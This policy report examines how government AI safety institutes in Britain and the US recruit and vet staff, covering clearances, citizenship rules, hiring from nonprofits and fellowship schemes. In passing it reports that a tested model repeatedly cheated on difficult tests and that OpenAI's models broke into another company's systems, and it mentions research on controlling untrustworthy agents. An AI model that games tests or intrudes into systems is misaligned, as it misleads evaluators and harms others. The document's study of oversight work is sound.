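On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that made some American AI testing classified. Judging from the summary in a letter to the White House from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, only the part on cyberattacks directly creates classified testing (Budd (2026)). The order requires the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) to build a classified way to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models, and to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier" models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with AI developers and researchers.

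The order probably does not require many AI researchers to get clearances straight away. The NSA already employs cleared staff who know how to attack computer systems, and it can teach some of them to test models. They would be new to AI safety, so training them would not take researchers from other employers in the field. They are likely to know less about AI than experienced researchers, who are better at spotting when a model does badly on a test because the tester gave it poor tools or instructions.

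The Commerce Department's testing center, still called CAISI when Trump signed the order, is the obvious place to find such researchers. If 10 of its roughly 30 staff needed Top Secret clearances to help the NSA, they could continue their unclassified work while they waited, so the center would lose little. Recruiting new staff would be harder, since people who could start elsewhere within a week might not want to wait five months for the most interesting part of the job.

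Classified testing also needs secure rooms and computers. Contractors told NISPPAC that they wait 12 to 18 months for approval of secure facilities, longer than almost anyone waits for a clearance. A small nonprofit that wanted to help with the new tests would face both delays. The 2025 defense authorization act created a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities rent classified computing and offices from a provider, which could eventually make secure facilities easier to get.

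Budd wanted the NSA and the center to work together, and asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible. If officials follow that approach and classify only tests that reveal a serious weakness, most AI testers could still work without a clearance. The need for clearances would grow much more if the government extended classified testing from cyberattacks to biological weapons or to models that resist human control.

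### Citizenship and residence

Citizenship rules affect AI more than the other two fields because a large share of leading AI researchers work outside the country where they were born. Under a 1995 US executive order, only American citizens can normally hold a clearance. An agency can give a foreign expert limited access for a particular project, but only to information the United States could share with her country, and only if investigators can examine the previous ten years of her life. A Canadian who has worked on AI safety in San Francisco for eight years cannot get an ordinary clearance, even with permanent residence.

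British rules place more weight on where a person has lived. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical jobs, but SC usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and DV at least ten. A researcher who moved from California to London in late 2023 to join AISI's predecessor would usually have met the SC residence requirement by the end of 2025, but could not expect to meet the DV requirement until 2033.

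AISI can therefore recruit abroad for most of its research but not for all of its security work. If it makes DV a condition of more senior posts, it can choose only from people who have spent the past decade in Britain, a much smaller group than it hires from now. The American center would face a stricter limit if its work became classified, because years of residence do not replace citizenship.

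### Whether the checks are worth the delay

Perry Russell-Hunter, who heads the Defense Department's office for clearance hearings and appeals, told NISPPAC that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end in approval. At that rate, the agency in Example 1 would lose up to 25 years of work each year to keep out one person. That person would be more likely to have debts than to be taking money from a foreign power.

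That comparison leaves out people who never apply because they expect to fail. It also treats every bad hire as equally harmful, though a single spy can do enormous damage. Although British authorities had cleared him, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

Spies could do comparable harm in AI by stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. Budd's letter also warned of adversaries taking American technology. The developer's engineers can often copy the weights, and most of them have no government clearance. Government testers who use the model on the developer's own servers cannot copy them, so vetting these testers protects other secrets, such as an unrepaired weakness in the model or a recipe it produced for a toxin. The case for thorough checks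 is strongest for the few people who see such results and weaker for colleagues who build ordinary tests.

The quickest way for agencies to shorten the wait without dropping the checks is to let people start after an initial review of their forms, fingerprints and main records, while the full investigation continues. In spring 2026 these preliminary decisions took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk jobs and 24 for high-risk ones. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people in vetting do not have to wait for the final decision, but only about half of agencies had supplied data. People who start early still need an interim clearance to see classified information. An interim Secret clearance does not normally give access to Restricted Data, so early starts help biodefense and AI work more than nuclear weapons work.

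Starting new hires on unclassified work carries less risk, and AI agencies have plenty of such work. A new tester could spend her first months building tests for public models, then move on to classified results once she is cleared. This works badly if managers invent tasks to fill the time, or if every senior colleague who could supervise her works in a secure room she cannot enter.

An agency could also clear people before it has a vacancy. It might sponsor 20 outside experts as occasional advisers and call on them in an emergency or hire them when posts open. Investigating some people who never joined would lengthen the queue for everyone else, so the agency would have to choose carefully. For AI, a small reserve seems worth the added delay, because a dangerous new model could appear and spread in less time than it takes to clear people who can test it.

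## Whether the AI institutes took staff from nonprofit groups

Before the British and American governments set up their AI institutes, a few small nonprofits were testing models or studying how to keep them under control. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of keeping future AI systems in line with human interests. ARC also started a model-testing team that became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI agents can do on their own. Apollo Research, which opened in 2023, looks for signs that a model is covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

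None of these groups has more than a few dozen staff. The worry is that a government recruiter with money, authority and early access to models could hire so many of their staff that the groups would stop functioning. Nearly every recruit would already work in the field, so the field would gain only if they did better work in government than they had before.

Some of the work at nonprofits and government institutes is nearly interchangeable. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release, and found that it repeatedly cheated on difficult tests, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Joseph Bloom, who leads a team at AISI, wrote in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that his team also tested the model before its release. A tester who moved from METR to AISI that spring might have spent June studying the same model.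 Her findings would have had a more direct route to ministers, but METR would have had one fewer tester.

### Who moved into the institutes

Christiano's move is the best-known example. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US institute, where his job was to design and run tests of advanced models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named four other senior recruits, two from universities and two from elsewhere in the federal government.

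ARC lost its founder, Christiano, but not its testing team, which was already independent. He had earlier advised Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce as a board member while still at ARC, and ARC lost much less by that arrangement. He is still a senior technical adviser at the American center. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and he now takes no part in the center's model evaluations, which is the work it hired him to do.

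Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported in September that its first researchers had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, a center at UC Berkeley and two nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. It did not say how many had worked at each or which researchers had moved directly from one of them. The taskforce also borrowed the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can help govern technology.

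In its next report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI, as had Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI. By February 2024 Chowdhury had stepped back to focus on other projects, and David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, had returned to research and advocacy. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) announced both departures along with the hiring of Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield from Oxford.

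The table sorts 25 people whom the institutes or the press have named by what each was doing just before.

| Previous position | AISI and its taskforce | US center | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Ilott, Beaumont, de Zoete, Burnikell | Kelly, Tabassi, Campbell, Latonero, Raman | 9 |
| University, including students | Rajkumar, Gal, Krueger, Summerfield, Davies | Russell, Reich | 7 |
| Nonprofit concerned with AI | Siddarth, Huang, Chowdhury | Christiano | 4 |
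| AI company | Leung, Irving | Burns | 3 |
| Other | Hogarth (investor) | Fall (MITRE) | 2 |

Four of the 25 came from AI nonprofits, out of 14 who came from nonprofits, universities or AI companies. None came from METR or Apollo. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang were on loan from the Collective Intelligence Project, and Chowdhury worked with the taskforce for only a few months, apparently while still running Humane Intelligence. Christiano is therefore the only person in the table known to have left a nonprofit for a lasting government post.

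Fewer moves in the other direction are on record. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to become the British technology department's first specialist in advanced AI, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Adam Beaumont went back to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Among the people in the table, one left a nonprofit for a lasting government job, and Irving, who came from a company, left AISI to start a nonprofit.

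### Why 25 names are not enough

This sample is small and badly skewed toward senior people, because institutes announce the hiring of a research director but not of a junior engineer from METR. The table covers fewer than one in ten of AISI's current technical staff, and several of the people in it have left.

The AI Security Institute's descriptions of its staff reveal little about how many came from nonprofit groups. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert mentions alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and leading universities. Its website says technical staff also have experience at nonprofit labs, but gives no numbers. Recruiters have good reason to mention the most famous employers, so the advert doesn't show that few staff came from elsewhere.

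Losing a number of staff that would be small for AISI could be serious for a nonprofit. In 2026 METR listed 25 technical staff on its website and Apollo listed 27. If one in ten of AISI's technical staff had come from these two groups, that would be about ten people, or about a fifth of the two groups' current technical staff.

The taskforce's measure of success may have encouraged such hiring. Hogarth tracked its researchers' total years of experience in advanced AI, which rose from three in June 2023 to 50 in September, 150 in October and 168 by January 2024, when the institute had 23 technical researchers. Experience at AI companies counted as much as experience at nonprofits, but newcomers to the field, such as an excellent software engineer from a bank, would have added nothing to the total.

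Nobody appears to have published a study of where the institutes' staff came from or how their hiring affected nonprofits. Anyone doing so would first have to decide who counts as coming from a nonprofit, because many young researchers spend a summer at one group and a year at another before their first permanent job. For example, someone who interned at Redwood Research during a doctorate could count as a recruit from either a university or a nonprofit.

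### The nonprofits grew

METR had 35 staff in August 2026, four years after Beth Barnes left OpenAI to found it. By November its website listed 32 technical and operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff, so it had probably grown a little more. METR and the British institute had recruited at the same time, and both had advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum. *METR is hiring*, a post from December 2023, offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, and *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute* advertised more than 20 jobs. According to METR's post, many of its research assistants from earlier that year had become full-time researchers, so the group was training some of its own staff.

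Apollo Research started in early 2023 and had at least 36 staff by mid-2026, according to its team page, not counting directors and advisers. In January 2026 it changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form, because it expected demand for its research and testing to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply (Apollo Research, 2026). A strict count of nonprofit workers would therefore fall by Apollo's whole staff that month, although most of them presumably kept the same jobs.

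GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, also expanded its research team significantly, according to its 2025 annual report (GovAI (2025)). ARC is harder to judge because there is no comparable series of headcounts. It is also the group that lost its founder, and one departure can matter more in such a small organization than ten in a larger one.

These figures show that the AI institutes did not empty METR or Apollo of staff. The two groups also could not have supplied most of the 100 or more specialists AISI has hired, because they have only 52 technical staff between them today and had far fewer in 2023.

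Comparing groups by location gives another rough check. AISI has grown in London, while the American center has stayed small, so if AISI were taking staff from nearby groups, London groups should have grown more slowly than Californian ones. Apollo, the London group in this comparison, had only three people in its San Francisco office in May 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), though it was hiring researchers there as well as in London. It is younger than METR, which is in Berkeley, but has reached about the same size. Two organizations are too few to prove anything, and Apollo and AISI can both sponsor visas, so neither depends only on people who already live in London.

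Neither METR nor Apollo has shrunk, so neither has been losing staff faster than it could replace them. The institutes may still have slowed their growth; METR, for example, might have had 45 people by now if AISI had never existed.

### What nonprofit leaders say about hiring

Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise enough money to become many times larger but could not find enough researchers, even for jobs paying up to $503,000 a year. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the group could study, and that he would be very happy if the field's talent pool were ten times larger.

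In the published account of the interviews, neither interviewee blames government for the shortage, although it is what one would expect if another employer were taking METR's candidates. METR's president, Chris Painter, expects government to help. He thinks more company employees might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, even though METR cannot offer them shares. A bill under discussion in Washington would require outside audits of large AI developers, and METR could do some of them.

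METR's salaries weaken the worry that government institutes outbid nonprofits for staff. Its top salary is about 2.6 times the most AISI pays below its leadership, and METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the leading AI companies. Hogarth admitted in October 2023 that the taskforce could not compete on pay and that persuading leading researchers to join was its hardest task. A researcher who leaves METR for AISI usually does so despite the pay, perhaps because she values government's authority, a visa or life in London. A smaller nonprofit with much lower salaries would be more likely to lose staff to AISI over pay.

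Many people want to work in the field. GovAI's *Hiring Manager* advert describes seasonal fellowships that attract thousands or even tens of thousands of applications. But the main shortage MATS Research's interviewees described was of senior people, so competition from the institutes is most likely to hurt nonprofits when both want the same experienced researcher.

### Grants, partnerships and free software

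The institutes may also have created work for outside groups. Seven of the taskforce's first 11 partners were nonprofits at the time, including Apollo, Redwood Research and the team that became METR. By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partners of all kinds. The taskforce could use these groups' skills without hiring their staff. But a METR researcher who spent a month preparing tests for the British summit would still have had to put off other work.

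The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it can mobilize over £15 million in grants. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has a larger total of £27 million because it includes money from other funders, according to a February 2026 AISI post. That averages £450,000 for each of the first 60 projects. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £27 million would pay one researcher for 270 years, or a group the size of AISI's technical staff for 2.7 years.

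A smaller program supports research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, energy grids and other vital systems. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that AISI and its partners had set aside £8.5 million for it, including £4 million for the first phase. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported that AISI made 20 awards of up to £200,000 in that phase.

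How much this money enlarges the field depends on what the recipients are short of. A professor who uses a grant to take on two doctoral students in AI safety adds two people to the field. METR also receives money from AISI, but according to Barnes it could raise what it needs anyway, so a grant may replace another donor's money and leave METR's headcount the same. AISI's support may still help METR stay independent, because METR refuses donations from leading AI companies and their employees and so has fewer rich donors to choose from. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office.

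Shared software helps groups that receive no grant. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free code library that anyone can use to build tests and run them on AI models. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) presented it as a way to coordinate testing across companies, universities and nonprofits. Apollo adopted Inspect in November 2024. If a small group would otherwise have needed one engineer to build and maintain its own testing software, Inspect frees that engineer for research. Twenty such groups would save about 20 engineers' time, probably more than the institute spent writing the software. Nobody has published an estimate of the actual saving.

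AISI also works with the groups it might have recruited from. Its *Sub Team Lead* advert, for a team that studies how to control untrustworthy AI agents, lists Redwood Research among its collaborators. A researcher who moved from Redwood to AISI could therefore keep working with her old colleagues, and Redwood would lose less than if she joined a company that kept her work secret.

The institutes account for only part of the demand for outside testing. Apollo said it changed its legal form because the market for its work was growing, and it has sold a product that monitors coding agents. It attributed its new Washington office to interest from the US government as a whole, not from the testing center in particular. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate.

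### Transfer, growth and recruits from companies

An institute's hire can affect the field in three ways. The hire is a transfer if, without the institute, the person would have worked at a nonprofit. It is growth if she would have stayed out of AI safety, and diversion if she would have worked for an AI company.

Previous employers are a poor guide to which of these happened, because the answer depends on the job each recruit would otherwise have taken, which a CV does not record. Suppose AISI hires a researcher who had already decided to leave OpenAI and would otherwise have accepted an offer from METR. AISI has then taken a researcher from METR, although her CV suggests a diversion. Similarly, a recruit from Redwood would look like a transfer even if she had been about to accept an offer from Anthropic.

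The evidence that AISI diverted people from companies is strongest for senior staff. Bloom thinks that the more senior people at AISI are, the more likely it is that they could be working at a leading company and have chosen not to. He was recruiting when he wrote this and stressed that the views were his own, but the careers of Leung and Irving are consistent with his claim. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company. A nonprofit was therefore probably not his main alternative. He now thinks he was wrong about where the research belonged, because company safety teams tend to choose from a narrow range of approaches and independent groups can try others.

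How much the field gains from diverting people from companies depends on the value of safety work inside those companies. In an earlier post for the AI Security Institute, Irving wrote that such work makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He thought the benefits often outweighed the risk, but found that argument uncomfortable to live with from day to day. If he is right about the trade-off, the field loses less than a company safety researcher's skill alone would suggest when she moves to AISI. It still loses something, because some research is easiest with full access to a company's best models. The field loses no safety work when AISI hires someone who would otherwise have spent the same years making models more powerful.

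The field has clearly grown, but the institutes are not the only cause. AISI, METR and Apollo together now have more than 150 technical staff. In spring 2023 the British technology department had one specialist in advanced AI and Apollo was just opening, so most of these staff must have come from companies or universities, or started there in their first jobs. Public alarm about AI might have drawn many of them into the field even without the institutes. An institute with a hundred funded posts made it easier for them to stay, especially for those who did not want to work for a company or live in California.

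The institutes have probably hired some people whom nonprofits would have liked to hire, and a few whom nonprofits already employed. The recorded moves and the nonprofits' growth suggest that these losses are smaller than the number of newcomers and company researchers who joined the institutes. This conclusion is much less certain for the American center than for AISI, because the center has so few staff that Christiano alone accounts for a noticeable share of its effect on nonprofits.

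### The data that would settle it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) could answer the easiest part of the question itself. It has a CV from every technical recruit, so it could publish how many came from each type of employer each year without naming anyone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists dozens of contributors, many of whom probably have public career histories, so an outsider could also start a count.

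To find out what recruits would have done instead, AISI would need to ask them when they accept, while they still remember their other offers. Some would name the alternative that sounds most admirable, so the institute should also track where the candidates it nearly hired end up. If most go to METR, Apollo and similar groups, the institute is mainly competing with nonprofits, whereas if most go to OpenAI or Anthropic, it is mainly diverting people from companies. Candidates who turned AISI down would provide a further check, since they actually chose between it and another employer.

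The nonprofits have the rest of the evidence, including how many people left for government, how long each post stayed empty and whether the replacement was new to the field. If METR lost three researchers to AISI and replaced them within a month with people from outside AI safety, the field would have gained three people. The field may have lost more if METR lost only one senior researcher but spent a year looking for a replacement. AISI has made enough technical hires since 2023 to reveal such patterns, but the American center, with about 30 staff, may never be large enough for a reliable answer.

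## Short periods of government service

Many researchers who join a government AI institute do not plan to stay long. Some AISI staff call their time there a "tour of duty", The Star reports. Fellowships, staff loans and fixed-term posts also bring scientists into Congress, NNSA and CDC temporarily. A short stay adds to a field if the person leaves more capable and keeps working on the same problems. If she spends a year learning how the agency works and then returns to unrelated work, the year has mostly wasted her time and that of the colleagues who trained her.

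### The main schemes

| Scheme | Length | Latest known intake | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | 1–2 years | 35 in 2026 | The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit |
| TechCongress | About 1 year | 16 in January 2026 | Donors |
| AAAS policy fellowships | 1 year | 148 in 2025–26 | Scientific societies, foundations and host agencies |
| NNSA Graduate Fellowship | 1 year | 72 in June 2025 | NNSA |
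| CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service | 2 years | 40 in 2026 | CDC |
| US personnel exchange agreements | Up to 2 years, with a possible 2 more | No regular count | Whatever the two employers agree |
| UK secondments | Usually up to 2 years | No regular count | Usually the host department |

The Horizon Institute for Public Service works mainly in AI and biotechnology. It says it places specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and pays them between $78,000 and a little over $190,000. TechCongress places people only in Congress, half with Democrats and half with Republicans. It says it takes no money from companies and that no donor provides more than 20 percent of its budget. Its fellows train for three weeks and then interview with congressional offices in February and March, so someone who finds a place at the end of March has only nine months left.

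The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its fellowships since 1973, mostly for scientists with doctorates. NNSA's fellows are younger, and most have just finished a master's degree. They work in more than 40 of the agency's offices, with a few at the State and Commerce Departments. The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) trains doctors, veterinarians and scientists to investigate outbreaks. In July 2025, 42 of its 95 officers worked in state, local or similar health departments, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026). CDC therefore pays for training that also benefits the health departments with the least money for it.

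Neither the US nor the UK government seems to publish yearly numbers for exchange agreements and secondments, so it is impossible to tell whether they grew or shrank in 2025 and 2026.

### How the fellowships fared in 2025 and 2026

The class of AAAS fellows fell by nearly half, from 281 in 2024–25 (AAAS, *Program History*) to 148 the following year (AAAS, 2026). The two sources may count fellows who stay for a second year differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Most AAAS fellows work in federal agencies, which were losing money and staff. Six of the 148 joined a special group of AI experts in Congress, and another six went to nonprofits, companies and think tanks under a new scheme. AAAS included both options in its call for 2026–27 (Vanderbilt University, *STPF Application Is Now Open*, 2025).

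CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service survived three threats in 2025. In February, CDC told the class of 2024 to expect termination emails but then kept them. In the spring, the health department exempted the incoming class from the federal hiring freeze only weeks before the class was due to start. In October, CDC dismissed officers during the government shutdown and then reinstated them (Swenson and Aleccia, 2025, *Hundreds of CDC ‘disease detectives’ fired—then reinstated—in mass layoffs*). A sister program for laboratory scientists lost at least 16 of its 24 fellows in February, according to Newsday.

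EIS is also getting smaller. It had about 140 officers in February 2025 (Malay Mail, 2025), but the classes of 2025 and 2026 together have 87. The cuts probably explain only part of this decline, because the class of 2024, which CDC recruited before Trump returned to office, had just 48 officers by July 2025. Applications fell from 340 to 274 between the last two classes.

Graduates who stayed on at CDC were at greater risk of dismissal than current fellows. Many of the probationary workers CDC dismissed in early 2025 had just moved from a fellowship into a permanent post, according to CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program*. CDC had paid to train them and dismissed them just as it could start to benefit from that training.

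NNSA's graduate fellowship took 72 people from more than 650 applicants in 2025, compared with 65 from 333 a year earlier, according to the *NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program Annual Report* from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which runs the program. Part of the rise in applications must come from a rule change that let in people with only a bachelor's degree. NNSA hired 35 federal staff at around that time, about half as many people as were in the 2025 class. There must therefore have been few federal posts for the fellows when they finished in June 2026, so NNSA's contractors were better placed to hire them.

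Donor-funded schemes avoided the freeze. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's 2026 cohort is its largest, after more than 80 placements since 2022, according to its job advert. Over the summer it was recruiting for 2027 (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026). TechCongress has placed nearly 140 people since 2015 and was also recruiting for 2027. But the two nonprofits together took about 50 people in 2026, far fewer than the 133 places AAAS seems to have lost.

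### Where alumni work afterward

Nearly every scheme reports that most of its alumni stay in the field, but the share depends heavily on what counts as staying. Congress had hired 30 of the first 123 TechCongress fellows as full-time staff, about a quarter, according to TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. TechCongress also says more than two-thirds of its fellows remain in the public sector. Both figures can be correct if many fellows move to federal agencies or state governments.

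The US Digital Corps, a two-year federal fellowship for young technologists, has the highest published retention figure. It reported that 95 percent of its first cohort chose to continue in government (U.S. Digital Corps, 2024).

| Scheme | Reported outcome | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Over 90% moved to full-time policy and government roles | Not stated | Binghamton University |
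| NNSA fellowship, 2024–25 | About 70% took jobs tied to national security | Class of 65 | PNNL |
| NNSA fellowship, all years | About 85% left for such jobs | More than 800 alumni | PNNL |
| EIS | About 90% continue in public health | Not stated | CDC |
| US Digital Corps | 95% chose to stay in government | First cohort | U.S. Digital Corps |

None of these sources gives a response rate or a comparison group. NNSA's figures include jobs with contractors and cover only the first job after the fellowship, so someone who left national security a year later still counts as a success. PNNL groups people who returned to academia with some whose jobs it did not know, so the true share for 2024–25 could be somewhat higher than 70 percent.

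European programs similar to EIS have published more careful surveys. In the survey described in *Field Epidemiology and Public Health Microbiology training*, 281 of the 732 members of an alumni network (38 percent) replied, and 41 percent of the alumni among them worked in national public health institutes. Recent graduates were almost twice as likely to reply as the oldest group, and people who had left public health may have been the least likely. In Germany, 64 of 91 graduates surveyed worked in the country's public health services, according to *Thirty years of an advanced field epidemiology training programme*.

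*Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (Winquist et al., 2022) covers 353 people who had held one of five senior or specialist public health posts, mostly between 2000 and 2016. Of these, 185 (52 percent) had been EIS officers. The share ranged from a third of CDC directors to 90 percent of the epidemiologists CDC lends to states for emergency preparedness. This is good evidence that public health agencies rely on the program. The study can't show how likely an EIS officer is to become a leader, because the researchers had no career histories for the thousands of other alumni. CDC may also prefer to promote people who came through its own program.

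*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compares fellows from four American fellowship programs with finalists who reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows. It uses the public career profiles of 2,141 people to compare how each group's employment changed after the application, which removes any steady difference that already existed between the groups. In the year after the program, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then narrowed but lasted at least eight years.

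Yet 57 percent of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterward. A high retention rate can therefore greatly overstate a scheme's effect. If 90 of every 100 fellows stay in a field, but 60 of them would have entered it anyway, the scheme has added 30 people to the field.

None of the four schemes specialized in AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons, and the study counts any state or city job as government. The method also cannot rule out that selectors picked the people whose interest in government was already growing fastest. Still, the study is much better evidence than a retention rate alone. The one federal scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows program, ended in early 2025 (Fernando 2025).

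### Geoffrey Irving's two years at AISI

Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and officially started the following April. He was its research director and then its chief scientist. He left in 2026 to return to the San Francisco area for family reasons. His *Reflections on AISI* explains what he had learned.

He had expected to set technical safety research aside and advise on policy. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. At first he spent about 80 percent of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and the rest on broader advice. By the end he spent 80 percent of his time working across most of AISI's research teams and 20 percent on alignment.

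He also no longer believes that most safety research belongs inside AI companies, a view he now calls "a bad take". He concluded that some of AISI's work is good because AISI is part of the government, and some because it is an independent group of talented people. His next move fits this view, since a nonprofit can also be independent.

He continues to urge people to join AISI because it is part of the government. In an interview with Reed on 29 June 2026, he said AISI had given him a closeness to national security agencies, policymakers and other governments that he had lacked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Foreign officials paid more attention to findings from METR or Apollo when AISI presented them alongside its own. He thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, because the companies already have so many that one more adds relatively little. He accepts that it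 would probably be bad if they all left at once.

Irving was helping AISI find his successor when he wrote the essay, and was hiring for his own organization by the time of the interview, so he had reasons to speak well of both organizations. But his advice is consistent with his own decision to take the government job when he already had a senior one at a leading company.

The new nonprofit, now called Resolution, launched in June under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). It brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a small group that studies the mathematics of how models learn. Resolution has since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and its only backer so far. $52 million of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The full grant is worth about £120 million, the same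 as the Treasury's October increase for AISI. Resolution pays well above normal nonprofit salaries and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch.

Besides Irving, AISI lost several members of its alignment team. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau were among the founders, and other team members joined them. They are still working on alignment, and Irving planned to go on advising AISI, but the institute has to rebuild part of the team while replacing its chief scientist.

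Junior researchers are also worse off. In its launch post, Resolution concedes that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and that it does not currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. Irving has just left AISI and taken several colleagues with him, but he recommends it to people early in their careers, partly because its senior researchers would mentor them.

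On balance, Irving's service probably enlarged the field. He went from company research to two years of advising a government, changed his mind about where safety work could happen and now leads a large new group. How much of this AISI caused is unclear, since he might have left DeepMind anyway once donors had this much money to offer. He is also an unusually successful example. The interviewer, Tom Reed, took a more ordinary path. According to 80,000 Hours, he tested models at AISI before their release, moved to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host. He no longer tests models for the government, but he can explain that work to a large audience.

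### Why two years suit a tester better than a warhead overseer

The simplest argument for short service is that people can accept a temporary pay cut. METR's top salary is about $310,000 a year higher than the most AISI pays below its leadership. A researcher who chose AISI over METR at these salaries would give up about $620,000 over two years and more than $6 million over twenty. Some people would accept the smaller loss but not the larger one, so an agency that insisted on long careers would have fewer candidates.

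People who leave government take their knowledge to their next jobs. A former EIS officer who runs disease control for a state knows whom to call at CDC, and a former AISI tester at a nonprofit knows what kind of evidence a minister can use. Newcomers bring knowledge into government. A researcher straight from an AI company knows how developers currently train and monitor their models, which officials would otherwise have to learn secondhand.

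Skills can go out of date quickly in AI because the work changes so fast. When AISI began studying how to control untrustworthy models, no developer had defenses, so its researchers invented some and attacked those. By the time Irving left, OpenAI and Anthropic were both running monitors of this kind. Someone who left a company in 2023 would have had no experience with them. But a tester who works with each new model keeps learning, so a long stay at AISI need not leave her out of date. Skills go out of date fastest for managers who no longer do research and for staff at an institute that has lost access to companies' models.

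The main argument against short service is that agencies lose knowledge when staff leave. If AISI's 100 or so technical staff stayed for two years on average, it would have to hire about 50 a year to stay the same size, compared with 25 if they stayed for four. Each new group has to relearn which tests gave misleading results and which company contacts return calls. Fellows cannot make up for a large loss of permanent staff. More than 10,100 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology, mathematics or health left between December 2024 and the end of 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*. That is nearly 70 departures for each fellow in the current AAAS class.

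The fields differ most in how long new staff take to qualify. In an invented example, a model tester needs three months to become useful, and a warhead overseer needs three years before she can judge a contractor's decisions alone. In a two-year stay, the tester is useful for 21 months, but the overseer leaves before she is qualified. The overseer would be fully useful for one year of a four-year stay and for 17 years of a twenty-year career. Real project directors at nuclear sites also need long training, and waiting for a clearance would further shorten the useful time of both the tester and the overseer.

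NNSA's fellows prepare briefings, help with cost estimates and support technical reviews, but they do not replace experienced overseers. Meanwhile, the agency sees who might be worth keeping. Some fellows later reach senior positions, such as Christine Bent, who now helps lead NNSA's work on securing nuclear material around the world, according to PNNL (2026). A one-year fellowship benefits NNSA mainly if it leads to a long career, whereas an AI institute can get most of the benefit from a new hire within the first two years.

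Even in AI, short service works only if some people stay. Somebody has to choose the tests, supervise newcomers and remember why the last approach failed. An institute could reasonably fill most of its research posts with two-to-four-year appointments and keep a smaller group of permanent staff to run each team. It would also benefit from staggering departures, since losing several members of one team at once does more damage than losing the same number from different teams.

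### Moving to a company the government tests

Short service also means more people leave for companies, including companies whose models they have tested. Elizabeth Kelly signed her institute's testing agreement with Anthropic in 2024 and joined the company the next year to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI. Nothing suggests that she broke any rule. American law restricts what former officials may do for a new employer much more than whom they may work for.

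Section 207 of the federal criminal code permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific matter in which they were personally and substantially involved. The ban lasts two years if the matter was only under their official responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. A test of one company's model would probably count as a specific matter. The law does not stop a former tester from working on that model inside the company, and it exempts purely scientific or technical communications with the government.

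Under a stricter rule for contracts, an official who held certain key roles, such as program manager, on a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from that contractor for a year. This affects people at NNSA and BARDA, who oversee or award very large contracts. It would not normally affect a model tester, because AI companies submit their models under voluntary agreements. A tester has to withdraw from work involving a company while she is negotiating a job there, but could otherwise join it immediately after leaving the government.

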